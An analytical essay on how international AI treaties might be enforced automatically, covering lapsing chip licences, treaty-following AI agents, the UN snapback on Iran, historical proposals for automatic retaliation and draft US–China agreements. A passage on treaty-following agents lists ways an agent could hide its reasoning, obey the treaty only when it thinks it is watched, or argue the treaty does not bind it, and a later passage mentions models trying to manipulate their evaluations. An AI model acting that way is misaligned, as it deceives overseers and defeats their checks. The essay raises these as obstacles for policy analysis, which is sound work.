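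Next, the treaty has to connect the act to a state, even when, for example, a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia through a firm registered in Singapore. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is answerable for its own organs, for anyone acting on its instructions or under its control, and for conduct that it adopts as its own. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, point out that these rules depend on the link to the state and not on its intentions, which suits an automatic system. They warn that there could still be no state responsible for the acts of autonomous AI agents, and propose a clause that attributes to each state the conduct of every AI system under its jurisdiction or control. Software could apply such a clause using a list of registered data centres, but a rival could then frame a state by secretly running a forbidden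 job on its territory.

Giving an accused state time to respond protects it if a sensor was faulty, but a guilty state could use that time to finish a banned training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. In 30 days it would perform about 10²⁶, roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate for the training of GPT-4. A sensible treaty would therefore require the suspect cluster to pause at once, since a pause is easy to reverse, and delay any penalty that does lasting harm until the state has responded.

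The penalty can end on a fixed date, when sensors show that the violation has stopped, or when the members vote to end it. If they have to vote, any state with a veto can prolong the penalty after the violator has complied, and a violator that expects this has less reason to comply.

### Why a government might give up the choice

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) explains why a government can be better off with fewer options, although governments usually prefer to keep their options open. A threat has to be credible to work, and its credibility may depend on how much the government would lose by carrying it out.

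Suppose the injured state loses 20 units from a violation and would lose another 8 by punishing it. Punishment cannot undo the violation, so the injured state loses 20 if it does nothing and 28 if it acts. Unless it is worried about its reputation, it will do nothing. The violator can predict this, so it cheats. If the injured state had made punishment certain, the violator would have complied with the treaty and neither side would have lost anything.

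Schelling lists several ways to create that certainty. A state can set a "trip wire", as the United States did by keeping a garrison in West Berlin that was too small to win but whose deaths would draw the country into war. It can stake its national honour. It can also give the means of retaliation to whoever is most resolute, which people were then using as an argument for sharing nuclear weapons with allies. Software that applies a fixed rule is an extreme form of this last method, because elections and trade interests do not affect its response.

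He adds two warnings that apply directly to treaty design. A threat deters only if it comes with an implied promise to spare those who comply. Let f be the chance that a state suffers the penalty although it has done nothing wrong. The earlier inequality then becomes

G < (p × q − f) × L.

If G is 10 and L is 100, the chance of punishment must be more than 10 percentage points higher for a state that cheats than for one that complies in order to deter cheating. If the chance is 30% for cheating and 25% for complying, a state does better by cheating.

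The other warning is that threatening total retaliation for any transgression gives an enemy every reason to commit a large one. Graduated penalties avoid this, but Schelling notes that having a milder response ready can make the severe one less believable, since everyone expects the threatener to choose the lesser evil. Automation could ease this dilemma, because the threat of the most severe penalty can remain believable alongside milder ones if nobody can stop the program from escalating.

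Committing to an automatic response is dangerous when the state would lose a lot by responding, because an error may trigger the response. Suppose that without the commitment, a state has an even chance of suffering a violation that causes a loss of 20 units, so preventing it is worth 10. The state should then accept a response that would cause it to lose 8 units, however often errors occur. If it would lose 200 units by responding, as it might in a small war, the chance of an error has to be below 5%. If it would lose 100,000, the chance has to be below one in 10,000. The designs below differ enormously in how much the state would lose by responding.

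### Chips whose licences lapse

The cheapest response is built into the equipment that the treaty regulates. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie described a version for American export controls, in which a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would block most of its functions unless it held a valid licence. A treaty could use the same mechanism:

1. The chip stores a key with which it can recognise the licensing office's signature.
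2. The office issues a signed licence to that particular chip for a set amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops or slows to a crawl until a new licence arrives.

The office punishes a violator by not issuing new licences for its chips, so the penalty requires no action. This reverses the usual situation in international politics, where inaction favours the violator. The penalty is also easy to end, since a new licence restores a chip within seconds.

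The length of the licence determines how quickly the response takes effect. If each licence lasts 30 days and inspectors discover a violation on a random day, the violator's chips can keep running for another 15 days on average. One-day licences would shorten this delay, but a fire or cyberattack at the licensing office could then shut down every compliant data centre in the world within a day.

The hardest question is who signs the chips' licences. A state that signs for its own chips will renew their licences even after it has broken the agreement. If the United States and China must sign for each other's chips, each government can shut down much of the other's economy, and might do so in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. The two could leave the signing to jointly built software that renews every licence unless the agreed sensors detect a violation, but they would then face all the difficulties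 of trusting an AI inspector again.

The regulated state also owns the chip that contains the lock and can examine it in its best laboratory. Nor does the lock restrict chips that don't have one. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China track down 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can audit. If the remaining 1.5% were a share of today's 20.2 million frontier chips, no licence would control about 300,000 of them. The forecasters estimate that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with that small a share. A state that could forge the office's signature could also renew its own licences, so the weaknesses in cryptography announced in December 2026 matter here too.

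### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

While licences control how much computing a state does, treaty-following AI is an attempt to control what the state uses it for. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that obey their government unless an order would breach a designated treaty.

A defence ministry might, for example, tell such an agent to speed up a research project by moving it to a cluster the state has not declared. Before acting, the agent writes out its reasoning. It looks for treaty provisions that the order might breach and finds the duty to declare large clusters. It considers the plausible readings and, if the text is unclear, looks up the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It then estimates how likely the move is to breach the treaty and compares that likelihood with the level of risk the treaty allows. Here it would refuse and perhaps suggest a declared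 site.

The tolerated level of risk needs to be chosen carefully, because small risks add up over the many decisions agents make. Suppose a state's agents may proceed whenever they estimate the risk of a breach at below 1%, and they take 10,000 borderline actions a year with an average risk of 0.5%. Even if every estimate is right, they will breach the treaty about 50 times a year.

The idea is promising because the commitment would execute itself. The agent checks only whether an action is lawful and does not weigh the penalty against the gain, so the treaty would work even where no one dared to punish the state. Inspectors would not have to read every order a government gives, which would reduce the transparency–security trade-off. A leading AI power could also commit itself almost irrevocably to sharing future benefits with weaker states, which now have good reason to fear that it will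 break such a promise once it has pulled ahead. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, because governments could sign a political statement and have their agents treat it as hard law.

Maas and Olasunkanmi also argue that ordinary AI agents will weaken treaties. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they may fear foreign sanctions or prosecution under the next government. An agent that follows its government's orders regardless of the law lacks these restraints. If such an agent broke a treaty, other states would find it hard to tell whether it had acted on instructions or on its own initiative, and would tend to assume that its government had ordered the breach. A government that intended to comply would then struggle to prove it.

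They acknowledge several obstacles. In 2025 they judged existing agents too brittle for the job, though AI-written submissions to that year's Jessup moot court, a leading student competition in international law, earned average to superior marks. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and training that penalises bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning. It might follow the treaty only when it thinks someone is watching. It could also argue that the treaty does not bind it because it is not a state. In a team, each agent could conclude that its own small step was legal and that another agent was responsible for any breach. Each new generation of models would need checking again, and a state could run unconstrained agents in a hidden data centre.

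A further weakness follows from their own legal argument. They argue that states should answer for their agents because a state supplies the computing power an agent depends on and can, or should be able to, halt it at any moment. This is persuasive as law, but a state with that much control can also halt an agent that refuses an order and give the job to one that obeys, or to a human officer. Treaty-following AI would bind a government that relies on its agents and cannot quickly replace them, and it would stop officials from breaking a treaty casually or without their leaders' knowledge. It would do much less to stop leaders who had decided to cheat and had months to prepare.

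### Sanctions that return unless someone stops them

Withdrawing a benefit is the most familiar response, and the UN Security Council has tried to make it automatic. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in July 2015, lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of that year's nuclear deal. It also contained a snapback, a rule under which suspended sanctions return unless a body votes to stop them:

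1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The second step was ingenious because it reversed the effect of the veto. Russia or China could normally veto sanctions on Iran, but under the snapback the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. A participant could trigger the snapback based on its own belief that Iran was violating the deal, without proving anything to the Council.

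Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the rule was due to expire. They had offered to delay the expiry if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight on 28 September, as the rule required.

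Russia and China refused to recognise this. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes, so their notification had no legal effect. On 18 October they joined Iran in a letter declaring that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired that day. The European Union had already restored its own sanctions within a day or two of the deadline. Governments therefore disagreed about whether the UN sanctions were legally back in force, and each acted on the interpretation it preferred. The restored UN sanctions also relied on a supervisory committee that works by consensus, so Russia and China could obstruct them there too.

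An earlier attempt had failed more completely. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use the snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and its president took no action. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back in force, but almost every other government disregarded the declaration, and a new American administration withdrew the claim the following February. The drafters had made every step after the notification automatic, but they had left room for dispute over who was entitled to send one.

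The League of Nations had the same problem. Under its Covenant, a member that went to war illegally was automatically considered to have committed an act of war against all the other members, which promised to cut off trade with it at once. But in 1921 the League's Assembly resolved that each member should decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the members imposed sanctions but left out oil.

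The snapback therefore automated a legal decision, but states still had to carry it out. In the inequality, it raised q, but L includes only the part of the penalty that governments actually impose. Iran also had less to lose than the drafters had assumed, because American sanctions had been hurting its economy since 2018.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, has roughly the opposite arrangement. Its members decide by consensus which countries to put on its public lists, so the decision is political. Much of the enforcement then happens without governments, because banks around the world become wary of customers in a listed country. Wagman (2026), who chaired the FATF's risk group and led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, recommends this model for AI in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. Under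 her plan, expert panels would assess companies and states. Those that comply would get market access, and those that do not would face escalating costs. She credits the FATF with changing behaviour at scale without decades of treaty ratification, by spreading responsibility so widely that evasion became costly. An AI version might work similarly if cloud providers, insurers and chipmakers feared dealing with a listed country. But banks fear the FATF's lists partly because American and European regulators can fine them, so the enforcement still depends partly on governments.

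### Retaliation without a vote

Proposals for the automatic use of force date from the beginning of the nuclear age. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, presenting the American plan for atomic energy, called for penalties that were fixed in advance and as immediate and certain as possible, for offences ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to interference with the international authority's work. His plan would have removed the Security Council veto over punishment. Another 1946 proposal would have bypassed the veto with a treaty obliging its members to retaliate automatically, without a Council vote, against any state that used atomic weapons.

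Such a treaty removes the vote, but someone in each capital still has to decide to order the bombers to take off. A government that dreads a nuclear war can find reasons to wait, such as doubt about who was responsible for a bomb that arrived in the hold of a ship. In 1946, only one country had atomic bombs. It would have had to carry out every nuclear retaliation itself, and no other member could have retaliated in kind against it.

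Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined an extreme form of automatic response in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He described spending perhaps $10 billion on a device that could destroy all human life, burying it deep underground and wiring it to a computer with sensors across the United States. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it would set off the device without involving the president, who might otherwise lose his nerve.

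Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. He thought his doomsday machine would do well on most of these and could even make an accident improbable, but it fails on control. He argued that the consequences of a failure must be considered however small its chance, and that a failure of this machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

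He also described a version that closely resembles treaty enforcement. Washington would publish a detailed code of everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do, and the computer would destroy the world if it detected a breach. The Soviets would respond by building a machine with a code of their own, and the first disagreement between the two sides about what a rule meant would kill everyone.

Kahn's criteria are a good test for the milder designs as well:

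| Criterion | Doomsday machine | UN snapback | Lapsing chip licences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frightening | Extremely | Only to a state with much trade left to lose | To a state that depends on AI |
| Inexorable | Yes | The legal decision is, the execution is not | Yes, until the owner breaks the lock |
| Persuasive | Yes, if others believe it exists | Less so since 2020 and 2025 | Yes, if both sides can test it |
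| Cheap | By military standards | Yes | For new chips, but not for replacing old ones |
| Unlikely to go off by accident | Possibly | Yes, a government has to start it | No, an outage could set it off |
| Controllable | No | Easy to start, hard to end | Yes, a new licence ends it |

Accidents are the greatest weakness of licences, but the weakness is acceptable because an accident would mean only some days of lost computing. It could never be acceptable for the doomsday machine.

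### What the 2026 proposals would automate

Most recent proposals for the United States and China are more modest than a self-executing penalty. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree on early warning signs that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, and specified steps in AI development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing power use.

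If a warning sign in either country slowed AI development in both, the two governments would not have to establish who was at fault, the step at which accusations begin, and neither would lose face by slowing down. But an equal pause would preserve whatever lead one side has. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten throttling to obtain a mutual deal. Washington would make that threat as an ordinary political choice, before any automatic rule existed.

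Software could apply only some of Wagman's warning signs. A meter can show that a data centre has doubled its power use, but the share of research that AI does by itself depends on what counts as research. A laboratory could probably report 60% or 90% for the same month's work. Someone would also have to judge how sophisticated an attempt at manipulation was. A workable pact might let meter readings trigger a short pause automatically and leave the rest to a joint panel with a deadline. It could borrow the snapback's rule, so that the pause continues unless the panel votes to end it.

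The pause responds to danger, so cheating needs a separate response. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance becomes the rational choice. More drastic proposals also need a way to deal with cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and track chips to check compliance. A talk on a treaty of this kind, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, considers sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure against violators. Governments would have to decide on both measures and carry them out.

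Even modest versions of an automatic response may require more agreement than the US and China can reach soon. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of talks cannot deliver mutual limits on AI development, or even agreed red lines for a crisis mechanism. Friedman makes a more basic objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He writes that monitoring can help show that a state has broken an obligation, but it cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement.

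### Who still has to act

Only two of these designs need no government to act after the trigger: the doomsday machine, which no sane government would build, and the limit built into the regulated system, whether a licence that lapses or an agent that refuses. Sanctions and treaty-bound retaliation still require states to act, even if the legal decision is automatic.

Built-in limits avoid the problem because they only block the use of a chip or an agent, which is enough if the forbidden act requires it. They cannot take back what a violator has already gained, and they do not penalize a state that has found another way to do the work. In Iklé's terms, they are closer to restoring the balance than to punishing, although losing the chips would certainly hurt a state whose hospitals and banks run on them too.

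They also last only as long as the regulated state leaves them in place. If a government sends soldiers into its data centres to replace the firmware, the sensors will report it and the licences will lapse, but engineers may have the chips running again within weeks or months. Rivals could make this harder by putting their newest data centres where each could seize or disable the other's machines, but someone would still have to give the order. A treaty that relies on licences therefore needs a second response, carried out by other governments, for when a state bypasses them.

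## Whether automation could bind the great powers

A great power can escape enforcement in three ways. It can refuse to join a treaty that would bind it, block the decision to punish it, or be so strong that nobody dares to act on the decision. An automatic response addresses only the second, because it makes the decision unnecessary. Whether a great power joins still depends on what it expects to gain, and whether others can hurt it depends on its weapons, its economy and its control of the equipment.

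### Punishment without a veto

Negotiators tried to stop vetoes from blocking enforcement long before anyone could have automated it. In March 1946, advisers to the US State Department proposed an international authority that would control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards. Musto (2020), in *Atoms for Police*, a history of American plans to arm the UN, notes that the advisers wanted no police force. They relied on early warning, since a government that seized the authority's plants would reveal its intentions and give other states time to respond. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN that June, thought this too weak, so he added fixed penalties that no state could veto.

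Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a much simpler treaty. It would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months, which would have affected only the United States, since no other country had any. Each government would punish offenders under its own laws, and the Security Council would keep its veto.

The two sides then argued about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Baruch wanted the international authority to start inspections at once, with the United States giving up its bombs only in the last stage. Gromyko wanted the bombs gone before the control system was in place. Either order would have required one side to move first and rely on a promise that the other might later want to break. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would have surveyed Soviet territory while the United States still had bombs and was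 learning what to target. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto because the other countries could outvote it. The UN commission considering the plan had twelve members, and in December 1946 it approved the American version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without the veto, a majority like that could have found the Soviet Union guilty whenever it liked. An automatic trigger would have met this complaint better than Baruch's plan did, because neither a majority vote nor a veto would have determined the verdict. But it would not have settled who disarmed first or provided a way, short of another war, to punish the Soviet Union, which had the largest army in Europe. Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee behind the original proposal, thought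 the punishment clause did nothing but give the Soviets a reason to refuse.

### The veto and the missing army

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, the Security Council can act on matters of substance only if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member votes against. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto its own punishment. Hartwich (2026), in *Nasty, Brutish and Short-Sighted*, concludes that the Council could therefore punish only the weak.

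The great powers had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations. When smaller states objected to it at the San Francisco conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show them that there would be no Charter without the veto. The United States and Britain had been similarly reluctant to be bound in 1919, when France wanted the League of Nations to have its own army and to monitor its members' armaments. According to *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020), President Wilson replied that the American public would not accept foreign inspections of its military, and Britain's representative took the same view.

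Article 43 was supposed to give the Security Council the means to act by obliging members to make troops and bases available under special agreements, but no state has ever signed one. The permanent members' military advisers tried to draw up the terms in 1946 and 1947. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute equal forces. The others wanted each to contribute according to what it had, so the Americans would have supplied much of the air and sea power. They also disagreed over where the troops would be based and how soon they would withdraw.

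The UN ended up borrowing soldiers from smaller countries. Political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield's *Foreword* to a 1963 collection of essays on international forces describes such troops patrolling the Gaza Strip and the Sinai after the Suez crisis. They did useful work, but mostly between parties that had agreed to let them in. The League's only international force, 3,300 soldiers sent in 1934 to keep order during a plebiscite in the Saar, likewise went with Germany's agreement and never had to use its weapons. If software replaced the Security Council tomorrow, it would have no army to send against a great power.

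### Atomic bombs for the UN

Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota who had helped negotiate the Charter, proposed filling this gap with atomic weapons. Under the plan he announced in November 1945, the Security Council would have an air force of five bomber squadrons and ten fighter squadrons at five bases around the world. Its members would be volunteers, no more than a fifth of them from any one country, and a tax on international travel would fund it. The United States would give each bomber squadron five atomic bombs, 25 in all, and then everyone would stop making them. Scientists working for the UN would inspect every country, including the United States.

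Three days earlier, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, had written to his cabinet that if the Security Council had atomic bombs, a great power could use its veto to protect itself or a small aggressor it favoured. An automatic trigger would have solved that problem, but American officials found others. A committee set up by the secretary of state considered abolishing the veto and saw "no likelihood" that the great powers would agree to expose themselves to a UN bomb attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that the UN had no territory, so any country that stored the bombs might seize them, and dividing them among several countries would only give each one a ready-made arsenal. The military planners also thought the United States was about five years ahead of everyone else, and they did not want to give up that lead.

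The physicist Harold Urey objected to military attack as a punishment. If the United States secretly made bombs and the UN attacked the factories, the attack would kill many people who had nothing to do with the crime, and Urey expected it to unite the country against the UN. He told the Senate that he would rather face police with sidearms who could arrest him. AI enforcement looks better by this standard, because a lapsed licence disables particular chips without destroying the city around them.

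Stassen revived his plan in 1956, when he was President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, but the new version let the nuclear powers keep their own arsenals alongside the UN's. Musto describes it as a way to consolidate an unequal nuclear order. Eisenhower's government rejected the plan even though it exempted the great powers from its main demand.

### Coercing a nuclear state

By the early 1960s the United States was officially proposing complete disarmament, with a UN peace force that by the end of the process no state could challenge. Bloomfield thought this amounted to limited world government and suspected that its proponents had not fully grasped the implications. Several contributors to his collection tried to work out those implications.

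In *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force* (1963), Hans Morgenthau says that such a force must be reliable and effective. To be reliable, it must be loyal to the political authorities and share their idea of law. Its effectiveness depends on how strong it is compared with likely lawbreakers. Better AI might make an enforcer more reliable, but it could not make one effective against a great power unless it also changed the balance of strength.

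An episode from the Holy Roman Empire fits Morgenthau's argument. In January 1757 the Empire's assembly voted for military action against Frederick the Great's Prussia, one of its own members, for invading Saxony. The Empire raised an army that marched alongside a French one. In November, Frederick routed both at Rossbach with about half as many men, and the Empire could not impose the penalty it had voted for.

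In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling considers a disarmed world in which the big industrial countries have given up their nuclear weapons but still know how to build them. He did not expect anyone to find an ideal strategy for an international force, since the existing powers already struggled to find strategies for their own forces. The international force would need a plan for responding to a country that began to rearm, which might involve occupying its factories, bombing them or threatening something else it valued. According to *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a study prepared for the US disarmament agency, Schelling expected the choice of strategy to become a central issue in world politics. Automating the response would move that dispute to an earlier stage, the treaty negotiations, without making it easier to settle.

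Nuclear weapons also undermine the traditional remedy for a state that grows too powerful, a coalition of all the others. Hoffmann (1963), in *Erewhon or Lilliput?*, writes that such a coalition could not work against a great power with weapons of mass destruction. He adds that it was hard to imagine the United States supporting a collective expedition against one of its own allies. A great power's exemption can therefore extend to its allies.

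The danger of nuclear war raises the expected loss for a state that punishes a violation. In an earlier example, an injured state lost 8 units by punishing a violation. If punishing a nuclear power also brings a 1% chance of a war in which the state would lose 10,000 units, its expected loss rises from 8 to 108. A government might still threaten to respond, but it would be reluctant to let a program carry out the threat.

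Another reason Hoffmann preferred informal restraints is that breaching them attracts less attention than breaking a law. He compared breaking a law to breaking a plate-glass window, which makes a noise and brings the police, and breaching an informal restraint to throwing a rock across an open field. An automatic trigger would turn every breach by a great power into a public crisis, including those its rivals would rather settle quietly.

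### Whether AI makes exemption less attractive

Advocates of binding agreements reply that great powers refused them in the past because they thought they could survive unrestrained rivalry, and that AI may change that belief. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and three colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments accept a halt. They concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one.

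How likely a catastrophe must seem before a government should sign a treaty depends on whether it expects to win the AI race. Suppose that winning is worth 100 units to a state, losing is worth nothing, and a treaty that binds everyone is worth 50. A state that expects a 20% chance of winning should sign even if there is no risk that the race ends in a catastrophe for all, because racing would then be worth only 20 to it. A state that expects an 80% chance of winning, and thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than losing, should sign only if the chance of catastrophe is above 37.5%. If it values a catastrophe at minus 1,000, that threshold falls to about 3%.

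The leader's view of catastrophe therefore matters far more than the quality of the enforcement. The United States was in that position in 1946. Many people argued that atomic weapons had made the old kind of sovereignty obsolete, and Stassen said it belonged with the divine right of kings. Governments largely accepted that the danger was real, and the UN General Assembly's first resolution called for the elimination of atomic weapons. But the United States kept its bombs, and Britain and the Soviet Union built their own.

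The advocates' case is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect. A country's own bombs mainly endanger other countries, while an AI system that escaped control would endanger the country that built it. A government that believes this has less reason to want an exemption, because the exemption would let it build systems that could harm its own country. But a government that trusts its own engineers and distrusts its rival's will still want the treaty to apply mainly to the rival.

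### A draft that keeps the veto and works around it

The draft agreement that Scher and his colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². The United States and China would govern it through a two-member Executive Council, and they could admit other members later. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. The voting rules make no exception for a member suspected of violating the agreement.

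| Decision | Who must agree | If the United States or China is the suspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowing a monitored training run | Both American and Chinese inspectors | Its rival can stop the run |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Both Council members | It can block the inspection |
| Finding a violation and recommending penalties | Both Council members | It can block the finding |
| Taking "Protective Actions" | Any party, on credible evidence | Its rival can act alone |
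| Ruling that such an action was unjustified | Both Council members | Its rival can block the ruling |

The veto can stop dangerous activity or protect it, depending on the stage. A declared training run cannot start without written approval from inspectors of both countries, so either country can block it. This comes closest to automatic enforcement, because the ban stays in force if the two governments fail to agree. But it works only at sites both countries can watch. Checking an undeclared site requires an inspection, which the suspected country can veto.

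The draft's complaints procedure is fast by diplomatic standards. It could establish what had happened after a violation but would seldom be quick enough to prevent one. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, while the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours.

To deal with a Council that cannot agree, the draft allows parties to take "Protective Actions". If a party has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligent AI, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it should try milder measures first, such as sanctions. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation.

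The draft allows punishment without a vote, as Baruch wanted, but leaves it to individual states. This avoids the veto, though not the problem Hoffmann described. A nuclear power that had just lost its data centres to foreign bombers might not keep its promise to do nothing, and its rival would have to consider that before attacking. Scher and his colleagues say that the threat of such action is central to the agreement, and that no treaty could stop a state from defending itself. They are probably right about the second point. But written permission to attack does little to change what either side risks by attacking, and it could give a state that wanted to destroy its rival's AI industry a respectable excuse.

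### Several hands on the switch

If great powers can hurt each other directly, they may not need a higher authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that each great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain a decisive lead. They expect a standoff, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. States would spy on each other's projects and make clear how they would escalate, from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. To keep the threat believable, they would leave important AI facilities open to attack, and they might eventually agree on shared off-switches.

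This arrangement requires less of the great powers, since they can start it without signing anything. But it also involves a good deal of guesswork, because a state has to judge when a rival's lead is becoming decisive. A state that waits for certainty may attack too late.

An older disagreement about how to prevent nuclear war underlies this. Some theorists want a world state, while the American political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes mutual restraint, a balance of power and strong arms control institutions. Craig argues that Deudney's system would amount to an American peace, and that illiberal nuclear powers would reject it. China could raise the same objection to mutual vulnerability in AI if American forces could disable all Chinese data centres but Chinese forces could disable only some American ones.

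A multi-state version of the idea tries to reduce the risk that one government dominates. An international organisation would concentrate most of the world's advanced chips in a few secure facilities and could cut off anyone who misused them. Member states could also halt dangerous work themselves, through means ranging from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. These powers would also protect them from the organisation.

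The number of states needed to operate an off-switch then matters a great deal. Suppose one of five members is under suspicion. Each of the other four has an 80% chance of acting against a real violation, and a 2% chance each year of trying to halt an innocent rival, by mistake or out of malice. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Members needed to halt the suspect | Chance of halting a real violation | Chance per year of halting an innocent state |
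| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of four | 99.8% | 7.8% |
| Any two | 97% | 0.2% |
| Any three | 82% | 0.003% |
| All four | 41% | Almost zero |

Requiring two members is a weaker compromise than it looks, because allies don't decide independently. If two of the four members are close allies of the suspect and will never act against it, the chance of halting a real violation under this rule falls to 64%. If the rule requires three, the chance is zero, so a great power with two such allies would be exempt even though the treaty gives nobody a veto.

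Good relations between the great powers might make much of this machinery unnecessary. Schelling worried that countries that had given up nuclear weapons would race to rebuild them in a crisis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that a stable political settlement would prevent the race, and that the world would never have disarmed without one. Friendly relations could support an AI treaty in the same way, but that is little help to governments that want a treaty to hold while they are rivals.

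### Leverage short of war

Control over chips may offer a way to hurt a great power without fighting it. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes taking something by force from bargaining, in which one side has to make the other prefer an acceptable outcome. He includes denying access among his examples of force. A supplier that refuses to deliver chips, or a licensing office that refuses to renew their licenses, doesn't need the violator to give in. Losing access to chips can seriously hurt a country that ordinary sanctions barely affect.

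This leverage lasts only while a state depends on foreign chips. Suppose a state gains 10 units by cheating and would lose 15 if its foreign supply of advanced chips stopped. Once it makes a third of those chips at home, the loss falls to 10, and even a guaranteed cut-off no longer deters it. China is working hard to make its own advanced chips, and each cut-off gives it another reason to hurry. A supply ban also takes time to hurt, because the violator can keep using the chips it already has unless their licences lapse.

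The bigger problem for a treaty between equals is that the United States has most of the leverage over chip supply. The key suppliers are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Washington could persuade or pressure them to cut off China, but Beijing could hardly persuade them to cut off the United States. China has other means of pressure, such as its hold on rare-earth metals, which it used against American industry in 2025. Each side might therefore be able to bind the other to some extent, but doing so would take a trade war that both governments chose to fight. If the treaty automated only chip cutoffs, it would bind China and leave the United States largely exempt.

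### Vetoes by another name

A treaty can abolish the veto and still leave some governments able to stop enforcement. Whoever signs the chip licences, maintains the shared model or hosts the data centres can obstruct the system, and a government that can stop it by ceasing to cooperate has a veto in practice.

Planners in the 1960s faced the same problem with military bases. One well-known scheme would have barred nationals of the twelve most populous countries from the peace force's top command and kept its bases out of those countries. Islands such as Malta and Ceylon were possible sites. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* objects that this would treat the most militarily important parts of the world as unimportant. It prefers Schelling's suggestion of stationing the force inside the large industrial countries. It also rejects leaving states in control of the factories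 and facilities the force relied on, since any state could then cripple the force by withholding their use.

An AI enforcer would rely on much more equipment than a garrison. Putting its computers on a neutral island might keep them out of American and Chinese control, but the spare parts, new chips and most of the skilled engineers would still come from a few countries. Placing part of the system in each rival's territory would at least spread the power to obstruct it, but the system would have to keep working after losing any one site. Otherwise, any host could block enforcement by shutting down the site in its territory.

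Smaller states have few such opportunities. In the draft by Scher and his colleagues, they can raise complaints, request inspections and recommend amendments. They also have the same formal right as anyone else to take Protective Actions, but few of them could disable a foreign data centre, and none could safely attack one in the United States or China. The two Council members can also amend the agreement for everybody if they both agree. Staying out is unattractive too, since the draft denies large clusters of AI chips to countries that don't join and leaves them open to attack if they try to develop superintelligence.

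A few smaller states have more bargaining power because the system depends on them. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, although its disputed status means it might have to accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it does with nuclear inspections. The Netherlands and South Korea could ask for a seat on the Council in return for helping to track chips. Countries without such industries would need to act together, perhaps by forming a coalition before the United States and China settle the terms between themselves.

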